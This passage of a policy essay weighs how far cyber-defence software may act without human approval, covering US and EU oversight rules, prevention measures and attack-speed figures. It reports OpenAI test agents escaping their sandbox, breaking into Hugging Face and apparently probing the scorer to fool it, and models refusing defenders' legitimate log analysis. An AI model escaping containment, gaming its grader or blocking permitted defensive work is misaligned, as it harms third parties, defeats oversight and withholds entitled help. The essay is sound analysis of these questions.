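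If the software has no authority to act alone, any attack that finishes before a person can respond will succeed. Withholding that authority amounts to deciding that no probability of attack is high enough to justify acting without a person. This may be right for intensive-care equipment, which the hospital has already put off limits. For an office laptop, it would mean accepting a loss of 9 to avoid a loss of 1, however high the software's estimate of the probability of attack.

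### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Sceptics in defence often appeal to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which Oktenli cites. This directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The US directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, which is a looser standard than it seems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances. Human judgement here means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. A defence official said in NOTUS's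 *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", though the directive contains no such general requirement.

Much of the directive resembles delegation within limits. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise it must stop or request more input. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department exempts some supervised weapons from this review if they fire only at objects and protect bases or crewed vehicles and vessels from very fast or very numerous attacks. In those cases the department accepts that the machine will choose and hit a target under a permission someone gave earlier.

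The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said other policies govern cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The best-known official demand for human judgement therefore does not apply to the US military's autonomous network defences.

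The directive's future wording is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement, but the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as policy later that month. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 90-day deadline, which passed in early September.

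The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It sets no time limit, so an operator who discovers a wrong action the next morning and reverses it could arguably satisfy the definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS found that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve.

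Britain and NATO use similarly flexible wording. An Australian Army essay in The Cove quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Practice may fall short of even a flexible rule. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of those projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300.

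### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act describes in more detail what an overseer must be able to do. It requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy.

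In most cases this describes a human on the loop. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, although for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also sets no maximum override time. A lawyer could argue that oversight is not "effective" if nobody has time to stop the action, and opposing counsel could reply that the operator can reverse the output afterwards.

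The hospital's isolation software probably falls outside Article 14. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Article 14 would matter more if the same software also controlled a medical device. The Act also excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

The oversight duty does not yet apply to anyone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026. It lists among the main effects later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. None of these changes what the oversight duty requires. According to another law firm's guide, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply from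 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

### Whether a standing order carries authority

Oktenli's claim about authority rests on a premise he doesn't defend, that people have authority over an action only if they could have intervened before it finished. Ordinary institutions don't require this. When a judge signs a search warrant, the police have authority to open a drawer even though the judge isn't in the house.

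Standing rules of engagement, the permanent orders that tell armed forces when they may use force, work similarly. The American rules let a unit's commander defend the unit against a hostile act or clear signs of hostile intent without first asking headquarters. A captain therefore has authority to shoot down an incoming missile even if no admiral approved that shot. Oktenli's own proposal depends on this kind of permission, because he would let a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible.

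A sceptic can reply that the captain and the police officer are people who judge the case in front of them. The rules set out what the captain should look for, but he decides whether the approaching aircraft is hostile, and he can be asked to justify that decision. When software isolates a server, nobody judges the particular case. This reply seems right, and it limits the comparison to showing that people can give permission in advance.

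The Pentagon's exemption for defensive weapons is a closer precedent, because those weapons choose their own targets. The department accepts this because each weapon defends a particular place or vehicle, fires only at objects, not people, and has a human supervisor. These limits reduce the harm a wrong choice can do, so less depends on anyone's judgement at the moment of firing. Isolating an office laptop fits this precedent much better than isolating the hospital's file server, which would harm patients on six wards if the choice were wrong.

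An earlier permission makes someone responsible for a later action only if they had the right to give it and the action falls within its terms. They must also have understood the machine well enough to foresee that kind of action and its likely effects, a requirement close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. And the permission must still suit the circumstances. Suppose the director approves a list of servers that the software may isolate in March, and in June a technician moves the blood bank's records onto one of them. If the software isolates that server in July, it follows the terms of her order but not what she meant by it. She may be to blame for failing to review the list, but she did not choose to cut off the blood bank.

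The Cipher Brief article also traces responsibility back to earlier decisions. If the operator cannot verify what the machine does, more of the responsibility falls on the developers, the testers, the commanders who set its authorities and the policymakers who approved it. Each of them can blame the others, which is a reason to follow Ghanem and name a single owner. Tracing responsibility back this way also counts against the sceptical view, because if commanders are responsible for what the machine does, they must have decided something when they set its authorities.

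An order authorizes only the actions within its terms. If the director's order allows the software to isolate laptops and it isolates the file server, that action is unauthorized whether it takes two seconds or two hours. The analyst might notice and stop it if it takes two hours, but she can't if it takes two seconds. In that case, unless something else keeps the software within the order, the director will learn that it exceeded her permission only after the wards have lost their records.

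## The view that prevention makes the contest of speed avoidable

In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his MalwareTech website in September 2026, Marcus Hutchins argues that defenders should try to avoid having to make decisions at machine speed. The dispute over delegation is about who should decide once an intruder is moving through the network. Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, would build the network so that the intruder has almost nowhere to go. If a billing clerk's stolen login opens nothing important, nobody has to decide within seconds whether to cut off the file server.

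### Where the time goes

Hutchins argues that attackers have long used automation to gain a first foothold. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day, and later worms spread much faster. Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, had infected 1.6 million systems by January 2021. It searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered emails and replied on their behalf, without generative AI. Once inside, attackers still do most of the work of finding more powerful accounts and moving between machines by hand. Hutchins thinks a simple script could do this on most networks, and that attackers haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough.

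The weakest part of his argument is his claim that few attackers have adopted generative AI. A reply on another security blog, flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, accepts the defences he recommends but objects that this claim rests on his private view of criminals' systems, which outsiders cannot check. It also accuses him of using a report by the security company CrowdStrike selectively, trusting its breakout times but dismissing its 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers. Its main counterexample is an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI tools to breach at least fourteen companies. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes another case, in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters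 of machines. Hutchins's advice still applies in these cases, because an AI agent that relies on stolen credentials still has to find them.

He next argues that organisations delay their own response. After an analyst confirms an alert, other departments often have to agree on what to do, and the whole process can take days. Suppose the hospital's analyst needs 30 minutes to triage an alert, and managers then need four hours to agree to lock a stolen administrator account. Software that triages instantly would cut the total from four and a half hours to four. In Hutchins's own example, remediation takes 30 minutes and the intruder breaks out in 29, so the response would be too late even if triage took milliseconds.

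This counts against products that speed up triage and leave the rest of the process alone, but not against Geer's proposal, in which the agent itself isolates the machine without waiting for a meeting. Hutchins objects to that proposal on separate grounds. He argues that a defending AI has a harder job than an attacking one, because it must read far more signals and avoid disrupting legitimate work, and he calls AI defence unproven. Early tests are mixed. In *PocketAgents* (2026), an AI defender confined the attack to the first machine in 13 of 18 trials, and in those trials it blocked the intruder 26 to 76 seconds after its first prompt. Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment could not show how often the defender would block legitimate activity.

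### The steps an intruder loses

Hutchins then describes how an intruder who controls one employee's computer can hold a whole network to ransom. At the hospital, that computer might be the billing clerk's laptop.

The intruder first looks for the passwords of more powerful accounts. When a technician logs on to a Windows computer remotely, Windows may keep a scrambled version of the technician's password, called a hash, in memory. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so an intruder who copies it can log on elsewhere as the technician. Credential isolation prevents this copying. Microsoft's version, Credential Guard, keeps such secrets in a separate process outside the operating system, where an intruder who controls the computer cannot read them. The attempt to read them can still trigger an alert.

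The intruder could instead copy the hash of the laptop's own administrator password. IT departments often set the same administrator password on every computer, in which case that hash may open hundreds of machines. Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution, or LAPS, gives each computer a different password, so the hash from the clerk's laptop opens only that laptop.

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. Hutchins adds that domain administrators, whose accounts can control a whole Windows network, should never use those accounts to log on remotely to employees' computers. This keeps an intruder from going straight from one ordinary machine to all of them. It also covers a gap in credential isolation. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) point out in *Heat-ray* that an intruder can start a program inside the session of someone who is already logged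 on and use that person's powers without reading any password. If only the clerk ever logs on to the laptop, the intruder gains only the clerk's powers.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks unneeded connections between them. Most employees' computers don't need to connect to each other directly. If a firewall blocks those connections, an intruder can't reach another laptop even with a valid password for it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests that isolating just one backup server may stop an intruder at a small company from reaching every machine a ransomware attack needs.

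If all four measures had been in place, the hospital's alert at two in the morning might never have occurred. The clerk's account would probably have had no access to the file server, and a program searching the server for passwords would have found few worth copying.

### Intent built into the network

These measures build some of the director's intent into the network. She has put patient care ahead of office systems, so an engineer blocks office computers from opening connections to ward servers. The block works however fast the intruder moves, and nobody has to judge whether the person using the clerk's account is really the clerk. Least privilege can also restrain the hospital's own security software. If the software's account has no rights over intensive-care equipment, the software cannot use that account to disconnect the equipment, even if it misreads an alert.

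An auditor can check some of this. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, defines a network's "segmentedness" as the share of all possible pairs of machines that policy forbids to communicate directly. For *n* machines and *E* permitted pairs,

segmentedness = 1 − *E* / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2).

A hospital with 1,000 machines has 499,500 possible pairs of machines. If it allows 50,000 of those pairs to connect, its segmentedness is about 0.9, and the average machine can reach 100 others. Dube shows that the auditor can estimate segmentedness to within 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence by testing 97 pairs chosen at random, however large the network is.

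The measure covers only direct connections. If each of those 100 machines can reach 100 different ones, an intruder who takes over machines along the way could reach much of the hospital's network in two or three steps. So it matters which connections the hospital permits, as well as how many.

Architecture has the same weakness as the earlier firewall rule, because it keeps enforcing an old decision until someone changes it. Permissions also accumulate. Dunagan and colleagues found that staff sometimes kept their rights over old servers after changing jobs, and that administrators gave large groups temporary access to a machine and forgot to remove it. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they exposed the organisation, much as thirty reasonable isolations closed the hospital's pharmacy. After a few years, the network may reflect its administrators' convenience more than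 the director's decisions.

### Automatic quarantine

Despite his essay's title, Hutchins wants software to act without asking in some cases. Certain alerts, such as those for copying passwords out of memory, are rarely wrong, because employees don't do this by accident. He would have software respond to these alerts by immediately cutting the computer off from the network and the internet and locking the user's credentials. He favors this "shoot first, ask questions later" approach because staff can always reconnect a computer, but "you can't un-ransom a network". He notes that most products for monitoring individual computers can already do this without generative AI.

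This is close to what supporters of delegation propose, and it meets Ghanem's main condition, that the organisation can undo the action. Hutchins differs from Geer in how much he would leave to the machine. He would give it a few fixed responses to specific alerts rather than a goal and a free choice of actions.

Hutchins asks what any single employee could be doing in those few minutes that would outweigh the cost of a ransomed network. The billing clerk is probably doing nothing that important, but doctors on six wards may be using the file server to check patients' allergies. The server therefore needs a much higher threshold than the laptop, as in the earlier calculation. Even if the response is a simple rule, the director still has to say which machines are exceptions.

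### How much the measures reduce an intruder's reach

Dunagan and colleagues report the most striking figure for least privilege, a 96 per cent cut in the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of an organisation. They studied one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and mapped which accounts had logged on to which machines over a short period and which machines those accounts could control. An intruder who took over almost any machine could go on to take over many others. The researchers' software proposed the changes that would block the most routes an intruder could take, and an administrator spent a few hours reviewing them and rejected any that would stop people from doing their jobs. The data came from a real network, but the 96 per cent is a calculation of how the accepted changes would affect possible routes, and nobody tested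 it against an attacker.

Models of segmentation also support this view. Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, modelled segmentation that gives each application or workload its own small zone, and found improvements of 60 to 90 per cent in measures of exposure and resistance to attack. In *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), an intruder could compromise more than half the machines in a modelled network without preventive action, and far fewer after segmentation and hardening (removing weaknesses from individual systems). An intruder could do better than either result implies by finding a connection that the model omits.

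Insurance records show what happened to real organisations but are less useful for explaining why. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 field studies, 11 of them from industry. In one, the insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for those that controlled privileged accounts and 1.44 times for those that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The evidence on cost is weaker. An IBM study of data breaches ranked identity and access management only twelfth among the factors associated with lower costs.

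These are correlations. A company that controls its administrators' accounts carefully probably does many other things well, and Marsh examined each measure separately without adjusting for the rest. The review gives no estimate for segmentation. Researchers often collect their data by scanning companies from outside, which cannot detect internal barriers. The case for segmentation therefore depends more on models than the case for controlling powerful accounts does.

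### What prevention leaves to be decided

Some systems are difficult to protect in this way. A hospital may own a scanner that works well but runs software its maker no longer updates. The insurer Coalition found that organisations with such software were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. The hospital could use segmentation to put the scanner in its own zone, but the imaging archive needs to contact every ward overnight. An intruder could use any connection the hospital permits for that purpose.

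Strict segmentation can interrupt legitimate work too. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (Dube, 2026) reports a survey of 400 American security practitioners, each of whom had recently worked on a failed segmentation project. About 85 per cent agreed that fear of outages or disruption had limited how fully they could deploy segmentation, and about the same share blamed the complexity of their systems, including old ones. These answers suggest why the advice to "do the basics" is harder to follow than it sounds, though a survey of failed projects cannot show how often such projects fail. Cisco, which sells network equipment, funded the survey.

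An organisation could instead wait and strengthen whatever attackers target. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, used a game-theoretic model to show that a defender who does this can compete with one who invests in advance, provided the defender learns from past attacks in general and doesn't overreact to the latest. That may suit a company that can absorb some losses while it learns, but a hospital might not be able to bear the first loss.

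Newly discovered flaws are a harder problem. Hutchins replies that an intruder who uses one still lands on a network the defender controls, and must then take further steps that the defender can detect. This is reasonable, but detection helps only if something responds in time, so speed still matters. The flaw may also be in the barrier itself. The insurance review reports that organisations with exposed devices from Fortinet, a maker of remote-access equipment, were three times as likely to make a claim, although this does not prove that the devices caused the difference.

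Prevention has limits even on a modern, well-run network, because intruders can use stolen credentials. A hospital billing clerk needs access to billing records, so an intruder with the clerk's password can read them too. Least privilege keeps the intruder away from everything else, but it can't block the intruder from those records without also blocking the clerk. A person or a program has to detect activity that is unusual for the clerk, such as downloading ten thousand records at night, and decide whether to lock the account. If the download would finish before anyone could approve the lock, the hospital still has to decide in advance whether software may act alone.

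Barriers may at least give defenders longer to make such decisions. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 cumulative hours to compromise a segmented test network modelled on several organisations, compared with four hours for another test network. Segmentation may not explain the whole difference. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) also found in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that an AI attacker eventually took full control of undefended professional test networks with several segments. The extra hours help only if a person or program detects the intruder and acts within that time.

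## How much time defenders have

Supporters of delegation and many of its critics agree that attackers now move too fast for people to respond, but Hutchins thinks vendors exaggerate this. Some figures in the dispute measure how quickly an intruder makes a first move inside a network, while others measure how quickly attackers exploit a newly published flaw or how quickly a worm spreads across the internet.

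### Breakout times

The best-known figures come from the security company CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, which Hutchins discusses on MalwareTech. The average criminal intruder in 2025 took 29 minutes to break out, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Google's Francis deSouza said that breakout times had fallen to under 30 seconds, which is close to CrowdStrike's fastest time but far from its average.

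CrowdStrike sells intrusion detection, and the figures appeared in a press release about AI attacks. CrowdStrike's own graph shows breakout times falling steadily since 2021. ChatGPT didn't launch until November 2022, so something other than generative AI must have caused at least the early part of the fall. Hutchins looked for benchmarks comparing the breakout times of AI-powered and human attacks and found none he considered reliable.

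The average also leaves out intruders who are stopped on the first machine, because they have no breakout time. And an average can make most attackers look slower than they are. Suppose five intruders break out in 5, 8, 12, 20 and 100 minutes. Their average is 29 minutes, but four of the five are faster than that. A security team that can reliably respond in 28 minutes would stop only the slowest intruder before breakout.

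### Newly published flaws

The Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of cybersecurity researchers, measures the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. According to The Cipher Brief, this average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects it will fall below an hour later this year and below a minute by 2028.

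These figures are about patching. They indicate how soon attackers may try to exploit a new flaw somewhere in the world, but not how soon they will try it on the hospital or how fast they will move once inside. The average also seems to cover only flaws that attackers exploit. Many flaws may never be exploited, so the hospital cannot treat the average as the time it has to apply each patch.

Recent averages can also look too short because slow attacks have not happened yet. Suppose attackers will eventually exploit ten flaws published in January, five after one day and five after 300 days. An average calculated in June would include only the first five and come to one day. By the following January, the average would be about 150 days. Unless the tracker corrects for this, part of the fall in 2026 may disappear as more data come in. The projections are even less reliable because they assume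 that a trend over a few years will continue.

### Worms

SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, spread much faster than any human intruder. The number of infected systems doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable system on the internet in under ten minutes, according to MalwareTech. If a worm spread at that rate inside a hospital with 1,000 vulnerable machines, it would infect all of them in about ten doublings, or 85 seconds.

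An analyst who needs 30 minutes to triage an alert can't stop such a worm. But Slammer spread without AI, more than twenty years before the current debate, so AI did not create the need for some defences that act without approval. A worm also repeats the same attack on every machine, so the barriers between office computers that Hutchins recommends would block most of its spread.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

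The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a useful check on the vendors' figures because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, the company responsible, published detailed accounts. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. During the test, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the exercises.

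*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That averages 2.7 actions a minute over just under 108 hours. A person at a keyboard could keep up that pace for an hour, but not for four and a half days. The pace rose from less than one action a minute on 10 July to more than five a minute on 11 July, based on the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

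Actions per minute are a poor measure of the agents' progress because most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents tried many routes and quickly replaced the ones that didn't work.

Hugging Face had described one agent conducting a campaign of more than four days. Later reports changed this account in two ways that affect the timing. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, after the agents had spent the first two days getting onto the internet and looking for a way in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and shared what they learned on a message board. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood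 Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Hugging Face believed that the intruder was trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Neither goal gave the agents a reason to destroy anything quickly. One of the timeline's authors told Forlini that the agents issued every destructive command to a cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang would have less reason to be careful.

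The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday afternoon. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives 4 hours and 53 minutes as the time from the first foothold to full control of a production machine. This is about ten times as long as CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The comparison is rough because the agents may have reached a second machine sooner, which would also count as breaking out. By 22:43 UTC they had administrator rights over several groups of machines, according to noze. OpenAI says the spread from one small part of the system to several of these groups took under 13 hours in total.

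Other AI-led intrusions may have been faster. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* cites a report by the security company Sysdig that an AI agent used a public flaw to steal database contents in under an hour in May 2026. Zero Hunt and Sysdig both sell security products, so this case deserves more caution than the Hugging Face one.

### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which most naturally means Monday 13 July. According to noze, the last recovered action came at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut network access. The agents therefore probably had more than thirty hours inside the production systems before anyone responded. The Tech Trenches newsletter *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, which is hard to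 reconcile with a last action three days earlier.

Hugging Face's security software detected the intrusion while it was happening. Several of its tools produced signals, but according to noze, the software did not raise the alert's severity as it should have. Tech Trenches reports that the on-call team never received an alert. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

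Permission to isolate machines on its own after a high-severity alert would not have helped the software, because the alert was never rated that severe. The permission would have helped only if it had covered less certain alerts, and then the software would also have interrupted more legitimate work.

Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July, largely because many of the agents' test runs had ended. The agents that had coordinated the attack were among those that stopped. This was lucky for Hugging Face, whose defenders didn't cut off the intrusion until at least a day later.

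### Analysis in hours, and the models that refused

Hugging Face says AI agents did in hours investigative work that usually takes days. The agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The investigation also had to be thorough. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found. If the company had replaced only those, the intruder might still have had credentials that worked.

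The investigators first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

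Hugging Face does not say how long the refusals delayed its work, but they show that a defender's speed can depend on prohibitions that someone else wrote. OpenAI had switched off comparable safeguards on the attacking models to measure their full abilities. A hospital that plans to rely on an AI model in an emergency should find out beforehand whether the model will do the work. Hugging Face recommends having a tested model ready on the organisation's own machines.

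### OpenAI had weeks

Machine speed had little to do with what happened on OpenAI's side of the case. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software store to pass messages. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents then overloaded the store, which failed on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

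*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Only on 19 July did OpenAI detect the activity that led it to the Hugging Face case. The companies connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

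Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June people received an alert, investigated it and reached the wrong decision with two weeks to spare. A faster approval process would not have helped, because the investigators did not understand the agents' messages to one another.

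### Attackers in test networks

Researchers can measure attackers more systematically on a cyber range, an artificial network built for exercises. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, according to MalwareTech. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no security software or active defenders.

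Hutchins considers this a poor result for what was then the strongest hacking model, and estimates that each successful takeover cost $8,000 to $42,000. But with only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The model's results were still improving when it reached its computing limit, so an attacker who could afford more computing might do better. Within months, other AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a real company with security software running, although they worked together and had many more attempts.

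The hospital can't learn from the test how much time it has, because the institute published no timings. Tests with defenders are more useful for this. In the *PocketAgents* experiment, the AI defender needed 26 to 76 seconds when it succeeded. That would be quick enough against CrowdStrike's average intruder, but only a response at the very bottom of that range would be in time against the fastest.

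### A time budget

Whether a response comes in time depends on the sum of its parts. Let *D* be the time for detection, *T* for triage, *A* for approval and *C* for containment. The defence confines an intruder to the first machine if

*D* + *T* + *A* + *C* < breakout time.

Suppose the hospital's software raises an alert 10 seconds after the intruder arrives and can isolate a machine in 2 seconds. A manager takes 10 minutes to answer the phone and approve the action. A human analyst takes 30 minutes to triage the alert, as in Nick Godfrey's estimate. As a rough guide to AI triage, a leading language model at current speeds would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to work through attack data as long as Hutchins's MalwareTech article.

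| Arrangement | Triage | Approval | Total with detection and containment | In time for 29 minutes? | In time for 27 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst triages, manager approves | 30 min | 10 min | 40 min 12 s | No | No |
| AI triages, manager approves | 20 s to 4 min 30 s | 10 min | 10 min 32 s to 14 min 42 s | Yes | No |
| AI triages and isolates | 20 s to 4 min 30 s | None | 32 s to 4 min 42 s | Yes | No |
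| Fixed rule isolates after a specific alert | None | None | 12 s | Yes | Yes |

Against the average intruder, the hospital can keep the manager's approval if AI does the triage. It could also keep both people if together they took no more than 28 minutes and 48 seconds. A 27-second breakout leaves 15 seconds, which is too short even for the AI. Only the fixed rule is fast enough, and it needs no AI. The fastest attacks therefore support Hutchins's short list of automatic responses more strongly than Geer's agent, which has to interpret a general order before it acts.

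The budget's weakest assumption is that the alert comes almost immediately. If detection takes an hour, every arrangement in the table is too slow to stop the average intruder. At Hugging Face, it took so long for anyone to receive an alert that the choice between human and AI triage hardly mattered. If someone had received a prompt alert that Saturday, even the slowest arrangement would have isolated the first machine about four hours before the agents gained full control of a machine.

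### What a late response costs

Defenders who miss the breakout can still limit the damage, because an intruder who has reached a second machine usually has to find something worth stealing or encrypting. But the defenders then have more machines to isolate and more passwords to replace.

In the earlier example, whether the hospital should phone the billing clerk before isolating his laptop depends on how fast the intruder is. Calling first was worthwhile only if the intruder did less than 0.25 of a possible 9 units of damage during the call. If the call takes five minutes and damage builds up evenly until it reaches 9, calling first is better only if the whole attack takes more than 5 × 9 / 0.25 = 180 minutes. The hospital would have time to call if its intruder were as slow as the agents at Hugging Face. If the intruder could do all the damage in 29 minutes, the hospital should isolate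 the laptop at once. This calculation is simplified, because real damage rarely builds up evenly. Ransomware, for example, does most of its harm at the end.

The decision about the ward's server depends much less on speed. At the 80 per cent probability of attack in that example, isolating the server immediately would do more expected harm than waiting for the clerk to answer, even if the intruder did all the damage before then. To justify isolating it immediately, the hospital would need stronger evidence of an attack, or a reason to think that a successful attack would do far more than 9 units of harm.

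The claim that attacks are too fast for human approval is a good argument for automating actions that cause little disruption, but a poor one for automating actions that cause a lot.

### Which decisions need seconds, minutes or days

Only a few decisions have to be made within seconds. These are the responses that Hutchins recommends automating, such as isolating an office computer or locking one employee's account after a type of alert that is rarely wrong. The hospital has to authorise them in advance.

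Isolating an important server, locking an account that many programs share, or disconnecting a whole department from the internet can usually wait a few minutes. These actions interrupt other people's work, so it is usually worth making a short call first. The hospital therefore needs someone awake with the authority to decide, including at weekends. If it cannot afford that, it has to choose between letting software take these actions alone and accepting the losses from waiting until Monday.

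Defenders have somewhere between minutes and days to patch a flaw. If attackers now exploit some new flaws within a day, a monthly patching schedule is too slow for systems that anyone on the internet can reach. But a patch can break a medical system, so the hospital needs time to test it. It may be able to block outside access to the affected system within the hour and test the patch over the next few days.

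Investigating, rebuilding and returning to normal work can take days. SANS's security course page, *SEC536*, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Once an intruder has lost access, the deadline depends on the harm caused by staying offline, which can be serious at a hospital, and no longer on the attacker's speed.

OpenAI had this kind of time at the start of July, when no attacker was forcing it to restart the tests by a particular date. But it resumed them two days after taking the software store offline, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

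## Whether intent can be written precisely enough for a machine to follow

When a response has to happen within seconds, the software can follow only what somebody wrote beforehand. The hospital's goal may be clear to people, but software can't act on it until someone turns it into measurements, limits and a list of actions. Each step involves choices that can change the goal's meaning, and the director may never hear about some of them.

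### From a goal to a permitted action

At the hospital, the translation might go like this.

1. The director states the outcome: wards can reach patient records, and intruders cannot take them.
2. The security team chooses measurable targets. For example, the records system must be available 99.9 per cent of the time over 30 days, and no account may download more than 200 patients' records in an hour.
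3. The director ranks the targets in case they conflict. Availability on the wards comes first, unless an intruder is copying the whole database.
4. The team sets a threshold for each kind of machine, meaning how probable an attack must be before the software isolates it.
5. The team lists the permitted actions. The software may isolate office laptops by itself, must ask before isolating a ward's server, and may never disconnect intensive-care equipment.

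Software can meet a target without achieving the goal behind it. If the team measures availability at the server, the software could cut off a whole ward from the server and still report 100 per cent, because the server would be running normally. Testing whether a nurse can open a patient's chart would be a better measure, though probably a more expensive one.

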